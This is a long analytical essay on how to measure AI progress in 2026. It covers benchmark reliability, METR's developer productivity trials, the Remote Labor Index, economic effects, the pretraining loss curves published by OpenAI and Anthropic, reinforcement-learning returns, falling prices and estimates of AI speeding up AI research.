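The results don't show that people are more reliable than models. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question without tools, and these people were right 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final benchmark. Someone with that accuracy who made mistakes at random would get four related questions all right only 68% of the time, with one try at each. The comparison also favours people, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved and that some earlier model had failed. But people and models fail on different kinds of question.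 People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and counting objects was one of their best tasks, though the models were weak at it. An employer therefore can't judge a model's reliability by what a person with the same overall score would get wrong.

The exam also shows how a nearly saturated score can hide progress. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, single-try accuracy rose by one point, from 96.8% to 97.8%. The score on the stricter measure rose from 83.4% to 92.4%, so the share of families in which the model would make at least one mistake fell by more than half in 75 days. Claude Fable improved from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Models are still less reliable than single-try scores suggest, but their reliability is improving quickly.

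### METR's developer trial and its update

METR's 2025 trial, which covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, is the best-known evidence that people can lose time by using a model that scores well. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The best models at the time could resolve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later wrote that the low merge rates made the slowdown slightly less surprising.

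METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

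The estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both new intervals include the possibility of no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned against posts that presented the middle row as proof of an 18% productivity gain. METR itself considers the new data an unreliable guide to how much AI helps.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

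An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks. Nine take ten hours each by hand and nine hours each with AI, while the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, a saving of about 25%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. As AI becomes more useful, the trial will miss more tasks like the tenth.

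METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved. They are less informative about the value of the work, because some developers chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI, and some produced work of different quality. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The developers' reluctance is some evidence that the tools had become more useful. Giving up paid work is stronger evidence than a favourable opinion because it means losing income, and the opinions of 2025 had been wrong. But people may also prefer AI because it makes the work more pleasant. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

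In a separate METR survey between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI had made them a median of three times as fast, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building a dashboard that few colleagues will look at. Both figures are self-reports, which the 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust.

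### Paid freelance projects

Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety developed the Remote Labor Index to test whether AI can complete jobs that clients have paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork and range from product design and architecture to animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which they judge the AI's work acceptable.

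| Best model at the time | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (at launch, 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | 21.25% | 51 |

GPT-6 Astra was one project behind Opus 5.5 on the October leaderboard, which did not yet include the models released in November. The best success rate has risen more than eightfold since launch, but the best agent still fails on almost four projects in five, so optimists and sceptics can both cite the results accurately.

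Some of the growth may come from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that the newer agents have a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, and that a second agent criticises each piece of work until the first has fixed it. The spending limit also rose from $30 a project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. These changes make the tests more like a serious attempt to use the models, but they also make the new results less comparable with the early ones.

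The index also shows that an automatic grader can rank models well but badly misjudge how much they have improved. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human reviewers on the overall success rate of four earlier models, about 3%. The judge then gave Opus 4.8 a success rate of 18.8%, but human reviewers had accepted only 8.3% of its work. That is roughly a sixfold improvement according to the judge, compared with about two and a half times according to the reviewers. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are still poor at operating that kind of software. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order.

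Long projects on the index are no harder for AI than short ones. Agents can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly. The Center for AI Safety concludes that a time horizon can't describe this kind of work. This seriously limits forecasts that use the length of software tasks to predict the automation of office jobs in general.

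Even a score near 100% wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers, because the projects come with a complete brief and leave out any work that involves talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) looked at this index and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected models with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but thought the tasks were too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job.

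### Revenue and productivity

Todd proposed revenue as an indicator because it is hard to game. A company can tune a model to a benchmark, but customers who don't find it useful can stop paying. The leading companies' revenue has exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*, so by that measure models have become much more useful.

Revenue also rises when more people adopt a model that hasn't improved, and some customers are paying for experiments they will later abandon. Price cuts can make revenue understate progress, since a company can deliver much more useful work for the same money. Revenue growth is therefore good evidence that many buyers expect AI to be worth its price, but a poor measure of how much better the latest model is than the previous one.

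Little of this is visible in the economy as a whole. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI and rising share prices, and would have occurred even if nobody had yet found the models useful. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

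That finding is easier to reconcile with fast revenue growth given how small the revenue is relative to the economy. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year. Even if every customer had been American, that would have been less than 0.1% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Customers may get value worth several times what they pay, but the total would still be small compared with normal fluctuations in GDP.

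Employment data show a similar pattern. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP, found only modest differences overall between the occupations most and least exposed to AI since ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, trends in the two groups have clearly diverged. These workers made up 7.4% of employment in the sample, so even a large effect on them would barely change the total. The pattern was linked to using AI to automate tasks, not to using it as an assistant, as one would expect if AI were the cause, though a correlation can't prove that. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that demand on Upwork, the source of the Remote Labor Index's projects, is shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects there have larger budgets and involve more hours.

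### Slow adoption or limited usefulness

Weak economic effects are compatible with fast progress because the total gain depends on both how good AI is and how widely people use it. Suppose people use AI for tasks that used to take 2% of all working hours, and it halves the time they take. The economy then saves 1% of its hours. If a far better model cuts the time by three quarters, the saving rises only to 1.5%, which statisticians could hardly distinguish from an ordinary good year. Use may also spread slowly, since a company may need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, while new models can come out every few months.

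By the same arithmetic, a later productivity boom wouldn't show that models were still improving. If AI use spread from 2% of working hours to 20%, the saving would rise from 1% to 10% without any improvement in the models. National statistics are therefore a poor test of either view, at least while most work is done without AI.

The Remote Labor Index does not depend on how quickly companies adopt AI, because the testers run the agents themselves. Its results partly support both explanations. Models have become much better at paid work in about a year, which would not show up in economic data if companies were slow to use them. But they still fail at most of the projects, which would keep the economic effects small even if every company adopted them.

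A trial could better distinguish slow adoption from a failure of benchmark scores to track usefulness if it compared a new model with an old one, instead of AI with no AI. Researchers would recruit people who already use AI every day and randomly assign each of their jobs to the latest model or the best one from a year earlier. Customers or maintainers would then judge the finished work without knowing which model was used. Few people would refuse to take part, since nobody would have to work without AI, and slow adoption wouldn't affect the comparison. If people finished much more acceptable work per hour with the newer model, the weak national figures would mostly reflect slow adoption. If the newer model made little difference despite much higher benchmark scores, the sceptics would be right that the scores had stopped tracking usefulness.

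## What produces the gains, and whether it can go on

Models will keep reaching higher scores only if developers can keep supplying what produces the gains. For most of 2025 and 2026, outsiders had to guess how much of the gains came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and bigger budgets. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that AI companies usually keep secret, and these settle part of the argument.

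### Steady gains from multiplying budgets

Suppose a model's score rises with the logarithm of the computing power that goes into training it:

score = a + 10 × log₁₀(C)

C is computing power and a is a constant, so every tenfold increase in C adds 10 points. A company that quadruples its computing power every year gains 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 points a year. If it only doubles its computing power each year, it gains about 3.

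If a company quadruples its computing power every year, its scores rise in a straight line when plotted against time but flatten sharply when plotted against dollars spent. If the price of computing power stayed the same, a company that began by spending $100 million a year would be spending about $100 billion a year five years later, still for 6 points a year. "Steady progress" and "diminishing returns" are both accurate descriptions of this curve, and the people who use them disagree about whether the spending can continue. If computing power only doubles each year instead of quadrupling, the yearly gain halves.

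The formula leaves out better methods, which change the answer a good deal. Thomas Kwa assumed in his forecasting model that in early 2026 developers were getting five times as much out of the same computing power each year. If budgets also quadruple each year, the combined increase is 20-fold, or 13 points a year. If budgets only double, it is tenfold, or 10 points. Slower budget growth still lowers the gain by 3 points a year, but that is less than a quarter of the gain instead of half. So a forecast of what happens when budgets stop multiplying depends heavily on how much of the progress comes from better methods.

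### GPT-4.5 and the turn to smaller models

*It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Lee, December 2024) described a year in which the leading companies had released smaller models with surprisingly strong performance, but no bigger ones that were dramatically better. GPT-4.5, released two months later, was the clearest test of a bigger model. According to *GPT 4.5* (Lockwood), members of the model's team later explained that OpenAI had used each whole number in the GPT series to mean a hundredfold increase, which makes half a step a tenfold increase.

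Leech estimates that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations and training xAI's Grok 4 took about 3 × 10²⁶. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used about a tenth as many as GPT-4.5. By the end of 2025, models with apparently smaller pretraining runs had overtaken all three. Grok 4 was also an early attempt at very large-scale reinforcement learning. It got excellent benchmark results, but Leech thought its abilities were the most uneven of any model's.

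OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 within months, probably because of its price rather than its quality. GPT-4.5 made things up markedly less often than other models of the time, and nine months after its release it was still among the top five on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

### Why companies stopped making models bigger

The simplest explanation is that pretraining had become less effective, so that a tenfold larger run no longer produced the improvement the scaling laws predicted. But the GPT-4.5 team told an interviewer that the model's error at predicting unseen text still fell predictably with scale, and that lower error "means greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways." Customers may not pay for intangible gains, however.

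Leech preferred an explanation based on value for money. He estimated that in 2025 an extra dollar spent on post-training gave a company about 30 times the return of an extra dollar spent on pretraining. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of trial and error, which is much cheaper on a model that costs a tenth as much to run. No company could afford to expand both at once, so they all expanded post-training, which was cheaper. Leech expected companies to shift back toward pretraining soon if reinforcement learning began to give worse returns.

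Vladimir Nesov, whose argument Leech added to his review, blamed the hardware. For every token it produces (a word or part of a word), a model has to read its active parameters from the chips' high-bandwidth memory. Those parameters need to fit in the memory of a group of closely linked chips, or the model becomes slow and expensive to run. A model with 4 trillion active parameters, at one byte each, needs 4,000 gigabytes for those alone. Nvidia's standard eight-chip server of the GPT-4 era held 640 gigabytes. Its newer racks of 72 chips hold about 13,000, which is enough for that model but not for one with 30 trillion active parameters. Nesov expected that next jump in size to be impossible until about 2029. The limit also affects training, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate a huge number of attempts.

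If either Leech or Nesov was right, pretraining had paused and would resume. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow gave a reason to expect companies to want to resume it. Experiments with open models suggested that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining, so neglecting pretraining would eventually limit the gains from reinforcement learning, which had replaced it.

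### Why reinforcement learning might be a one-time boost

A model gets a correction on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right. That result carries one bit of information if success and failure were equally likely, and less otherwise. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the result carries about 0.08 bits on average. Leech quotes an estimate that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of training on worked examples. The problem should get worse as tasks get longer, because a week-long project that ends in a single pass or fail uses far more computation per bit.

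That comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of what a model learns from predicting web pages has little to do with finishing a job, while the single bit records whether the job was finished. But it suggests that reinforcement learning needs a great deal of computing power to keep producing gains.

Suppose a company has a budget of 100 units of computing power, of which it uses 99 for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning, and that each tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning adds 10 points.

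| Reinforcement learning | Total budget | Points gained so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 109 | 10 |
| 100 | 199 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 30 |

The company only has to double its budget to gain the first 20 points, but it has to multiply the budget by another five and a half to gain the next 10. From outside, progress looks like it speeds up and then returns to its old pace, which some forecasters expected to happen in 2026 or 2027.

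There may also be a limit that more spending can't raise. On one theory, which Leech mentions without endorsing, reinforcement learning only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If the pretrained model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, training can make it succeed on the first try, but it can't teach the model to solve problems it would never have solved. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* raised the similar possibility that the quality of the training tasks and rewards sets the limit, in which case bigger models would gain less. It added that this was probably true only of problem-solving in coding, mathematics and science, where companies had already made the easy gains, and that they had hardly begun to train models to carry out long tasks on their own. Agents became much better at long software jobs over the following year, which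 supports that judgment.

### What pretraining loss measures

These explanations are about what happened inside the companies, so benchmark scores were never going to decide between them. Pretraining loss is more useful because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers over a large body of text:

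loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if the model always gives the right token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it always gives it a probability of one half. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

The test text has to be new to the model, because a model can score well on text it has memorized. OpenAI uses its own private code, which the GPT-4.5 team called the best test of this kind they had. They joked that a model is its loss on the company's codebase.

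On that test GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.761. The typical probability the models assigned to the correct next token (the geometric mean) therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These small differences multiply with each token, so lowering the loss by 0.15 makes the exact correct text of a 100-token passage about three million times as probable.

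### The two companies' curves

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He argued that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training better predictors, so progress in prediction is what to track. He also wanted companies to agree on common limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 4 December his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve and several objections to the plan.

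For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss curve in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss was nearly flat from 2022 until February 2026, falling by about 0.022 a year, and then fell by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Raschka took the curve as proof that pretraining had never hit a plateau and had only been boring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out how little had changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that OpenAI's progress in that time had come almost entirely from later training and reasoning. The two readings are compatible. OpenAI's main models had stopped getting better at prediction, but the company could still lower the loss by paying for a much larger run, as it did with GPT-4.5 (0.876). This supports the explanations based on cost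 over the idea that pretraining had stopped working.

The size of the later drop is harder to explain by spending. GPT-4.5's training run used roughly ten times as much computing power, and its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.143 lower than GPT-4o's, a drop about five times as large. If each tenfold increase in computing power lowered the loss by the same amount, achieving that drop through scale alone would have required a 100,000-fold increase. This calculation is crude, and GPT-4.5 may have been inefficient for its size, but no plausible error would explain a gap that large. Most of the drop must have come from better methods or better data.

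The philosopher Toby Ord, who also writes on AI scaling, worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement, partly because recent models train on more code and OpenAI's test consists of code. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but noted that OpenAI says the test set is small. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, so their losses per token may not be comparable. If GPT-4o used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information, and a model that predicted the code equally well would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement that the chart doesn't show, unless OpenAI corrected for the difference.

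Anthropic's curve is a partial check on OpenAI's, since the company used its own data. Its losses are in different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). The Chinese technology site 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. From then until November, it fell at the same rate among released models, and about twice as fast counting a model that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's figures therefore support a change of pace, but a much smaller one than OpenAI's. OpenAI's sevenfold figure probably reflects how little its pretraining had improved before 2026 as much as how fast it has improved since.

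Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI already had an internal model at 0.732 in November. Getting from there to 0.68 to 0.70 would take two and a half to four months at the rate since February, or one and a half to two and a half years at the older rate. But nobody has shown what a loss of 0.70 will bring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

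### Similar loss, very different ability

Kaplan objected mainly that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table uses the figures in 机器之心's report. The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
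| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased Claude model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to work through a problem before answering. The loss test can't measure this skill because the model must predict the next token immediately, with no room to reason. Some of the 22 points came from inference compute, since o3 also uses far more computation per answer than GPT-4o.

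GPT-4.5 was clearly a better predictor than o3 but scored 12 points lower. It scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and some of that lead may have come from newer post-training. A tenfold larger pretraining run therefore raised the score at most half as much as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning did in the same period. This is probably the best available evidence for Leech's view that bigger models were poor value in 2025.

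The relation between loss and ability has not been stable since then either. OpenAI gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely moved, then another 27 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra while the loss fell by 0.141. According to 机器之心, METR also found that Epoch's index had not sped up nearly as much as the decline in OpenAI's loss. The sevenfold change therefore does not mean that AI progress accelerated sevenfold.

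Loss may also become a less reliable measure if companies agree to limit how low it can go. Kaplan argued that customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer could make its loss look worse while losing almost nothing, for example by changing how it ends the pretraining run.

### Reinforcement learning in 2026

The expected slowdown did not come. Mythos Preview exceeded 16 hours, the longest time horizon that METR's tasks can reliably measure, and Anthropic's pace of progress has probably risen since. This alone doesn't refute the argument that the boost was a one-time gain, because pretraining began improving again around the time the boost was due to fade and could have replaced it as the source of progress.

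Comparing models with nearly equal loss avoids some of this. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic's Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss, about 1.3 points a month. Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 4.7 points within three months, more than 1.5 points a month, with a loss only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher than the unreleased model of August 2026, which has almost the same loss. These figures give no sign that whatever Anthropic does after pretraining was adding points more slowly in 2026 than in 2024 and early 2025.

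This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning had stopped producing gains by 2026. It is weaker than it looks, because each comparison involves only two models, and the unreleased one may have had less post-training than a finished product. It also doesn't address the argument about cost. If Anthropic spent ten times as much for each of those points as it did in 2024, returns are diminishing even though the gains are steady, as in the example with logarithms. Anthropic has not published what it spends on this stage.

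Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures the same thing across more models. Using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which eases Ord's worry a little. Ivanov doesn't know whether it holds for the leading closed models. It might not, partly because developers of open models can train on the answers of stronger ones. He also fitted a constant yearly gain, so his result can't show whether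 that gain was shrinking.

The gains may not divide cleanly between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model, so better pretraining in 2026 may have made it more effective. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The size of the gains also depends on the benchmark. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's composite index. But it scored 100% against Sol's 78.5% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, and 99.2% against 68.7% on a test of reverse-engineering finished programs.

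### Progress without larger runs

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often much less. That is under a quarter of Leech's estimate for GPT-4.5, a far weaker model. Mythos Preview may be an exception. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability over the past few years to better algorithms. He thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations.

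The version of the plateau argument based on the cost of ever-larger training runs has failed, at least for now. Nesov's forecast has not failed, because it was about the size of models that the hardware can serve, and Anthropic made progress without the enormous models he had ruled out. But his argument led people to expect, wrongly, that pretraining would struggle until the hardware arrived.

However, finding better algorithms also takes computing power. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Spending may therefore have moved from the final training run to the search for better methods, and that search could have diminishing returns too. Raschka asked to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Total research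 spending would be an even better measure to put there, but neither company has published such a chart.

### The falling price of a given score

Price is the one measure on which nobody sees a slowdown. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated for Epoch AI the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, computing power has become cheaper only about a sixth as fast, so cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the drop.

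The most commonly repeated example shows a larger price drop than the average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold drop. At 13-fold a year, the price would have dropped about 45-fold in that time.

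Falling prices don't show whether progress is slowing at the frontier, the highest level of performance anyone can reach at any price. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) stresses that Epoch tracked the cost of a fixed level of performance. If the best models stopped improving tomorrow, engineers could spend years training smaller models to match them, and the price of today's scores would keep falling. Companies could also put all their effort into stronger models while the price of older abilities hardly fell.

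Cheaper models do help the frontier indirectly. Reinforcement learning consists largely of paying for a model's attempts at tasks, so a developer that can run an equally capable model for a thirteenth of the cost can afford 13 times as many attempts. By the rule of 10 points per tenfold increase, that would add about 11 points without a larger budget. The real saving is smaller, because the models that most need training are the newest and most expensive. But it still weakens the budget argument, which depends on the price of an attempt staying the same.

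## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Better models help developers build the next ones partly by making attempts cheaper. They can also do some of the researchers' work. If that help grows large enough, each generation will arrive sooner than the last, and progress could keep speeding up even after budgets stop multiplying. For most of 2026, the main direct evidence on how much AI helps inside the leading companies was researchers' reports to their employers.

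### Anthropic's surveys

In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated how much more productive Claude Opus 4.6 made them. The median answer was twice as productive, and the mean was 2.5 times. By April, the average estimate for Mythos Preview was four times. Todd calculated that at that rate, productivity would grow about 16-fold in a year.

Anthropic also asked 18 researchers whether Mythos Preview could replace a junior colleague, and one thought it already could. Four others gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffold. Nobody had thought that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would drop if it discussed the question further with the respondents.

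Todd doubted the size of the gains. The survey was informal and leaned toward heavy users of AI, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial had felt faster with AI while working more slowly. He also noted that Opus 4.6's time horizon was only about an hour at 80% reliability, on tasks better defined than most research. He thought such a model could take over less than half of a researcher's work, which would make the researcher less than twice as fast.

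Anthropic had also cited a staff survey in its February risk report to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey was weak evidence for this claim because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Surveys like these therefore provide weak support for both reassuring and alarming conclusions.

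Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported smaller gains. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

### What "four times as productive" could mean

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had not explained what its staff were estimating. He preferred to ask about serial labor acceleration, which is how many times faster the staff would have to do everything, including meetings, reading and thinking, for the company to be just as well off without AI as it is now. A fourfold acceleration would mean that AI helps the company as much as if every employee could do four hours' work in each hour.

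Other definitions give larger numbers for the same situation. A company could ask how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, or how many extra people it would need to hire to make up for losing AI. Hiring four times as many people helps much less than making the existing staff four times as fast, because a bigger team has to divide the work and coordinate.

A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. A researcher spends half her week writing code and half on other work, and AI makes her coding seven times as fast. Without AI, the same code would take her three and a half weeks and the other work half a week, so she can truthfully say that AI makes her four times as fast at her current mix of work. But her discoveries won't increase sevenfold along with her code if she has no more time to decide what to test. In a standard economic model that gives code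 and other work equal weight, her research output is multiplied by the square root of seven, or about 2.6.

Greenblatt's own rough guess for serial labor acceleration at Anthropic was 1.55 times, and 1.75 times for research engineering alone. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, he had estimated that research engineers were working 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by spring. He thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

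If he came to believe the true figure was four, his median date for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3. His median for AI R&D parity, a later milestone at which AI matches people at AI research as a whole, would move from five years away to about two and a half. Most of that change would come from learning that models were already much closer to automating research than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress.

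He expected some people at Anthropic to move their forecasts later if they learned the true figure was well below four. Uplift is therefore unusually useful to measure, because both sides say in advance what would change their minds. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its exact question and its leaders' own estimates or, preferably, to let outsiders interview the staff.

### Why progress speeds up less than the staff

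A researcher who can write experiments four times as fast still has to wait for the same chips to run them. Greenblatt estimates the effect as

research speed-up = L^0.55 × C^0.45.

L is serial labor acceleration and C is the increase in computing power available for experiments. Research goes four times as fast if both rise fourfold, and about 2.1 times as fast if only L does.

Better research is also only one source of progress. Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to larger training runs, which do not grow any sooner because the staff work faster. So

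overall speed-up = 2/3 × research speed-up + 1/3.

At a labor acceleration of four, this comes to about 1.75. Doubling overall progress would take a labor acceleration of about 5.3.

Todd's figures give nearly the same result. He estimated that a labor acceleration of 1.6 made overall progress 1.2 times as fast, and 1.2 is about 1.6 to the power of 0.39. Raising 4 to that power gives 1.7. Both results agree with Anthropic's estimate that even a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress.

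The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the overall speed-up for each labor exponent if computing power for experiments stays the same.

| Serial labor acceleration | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Anthropic also wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40 times. That is hard to reconcile with any column, since a labor acceleration of 21 would be enough even with the lowest exponent. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about eight. Either Anthropic's surveys were not measuring anything like serial labor acceleration, or the company believed that faster staff speed up research far less than outside forecasters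 think. The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling of overall progress as a warning threshold.

### Eight times as much code

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone how productive they felt. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In the simplest version of his model,

researcher uplift = M^β,

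where M is the increase in code and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, uplift is 2.8.

This formula assumes a particular balance between code and other work, but the answer hardly changes with other assumptions. If extra code is of little use without more thought, researchers should spend less of their time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make coding over 20 times as fast, and the time saved would still bring their uplift to about 2.75. If code can largely replace other work, they should code nearly all day. They would then need AI to make coding only about four times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and their uplift would be about 3.1.

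The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI. Kwa used the middle of that range to cut the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. A version of his model in which AI helps most with unimportant code then gave about a twofold uplift. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, and some may do so simply because they enjoy it. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks.

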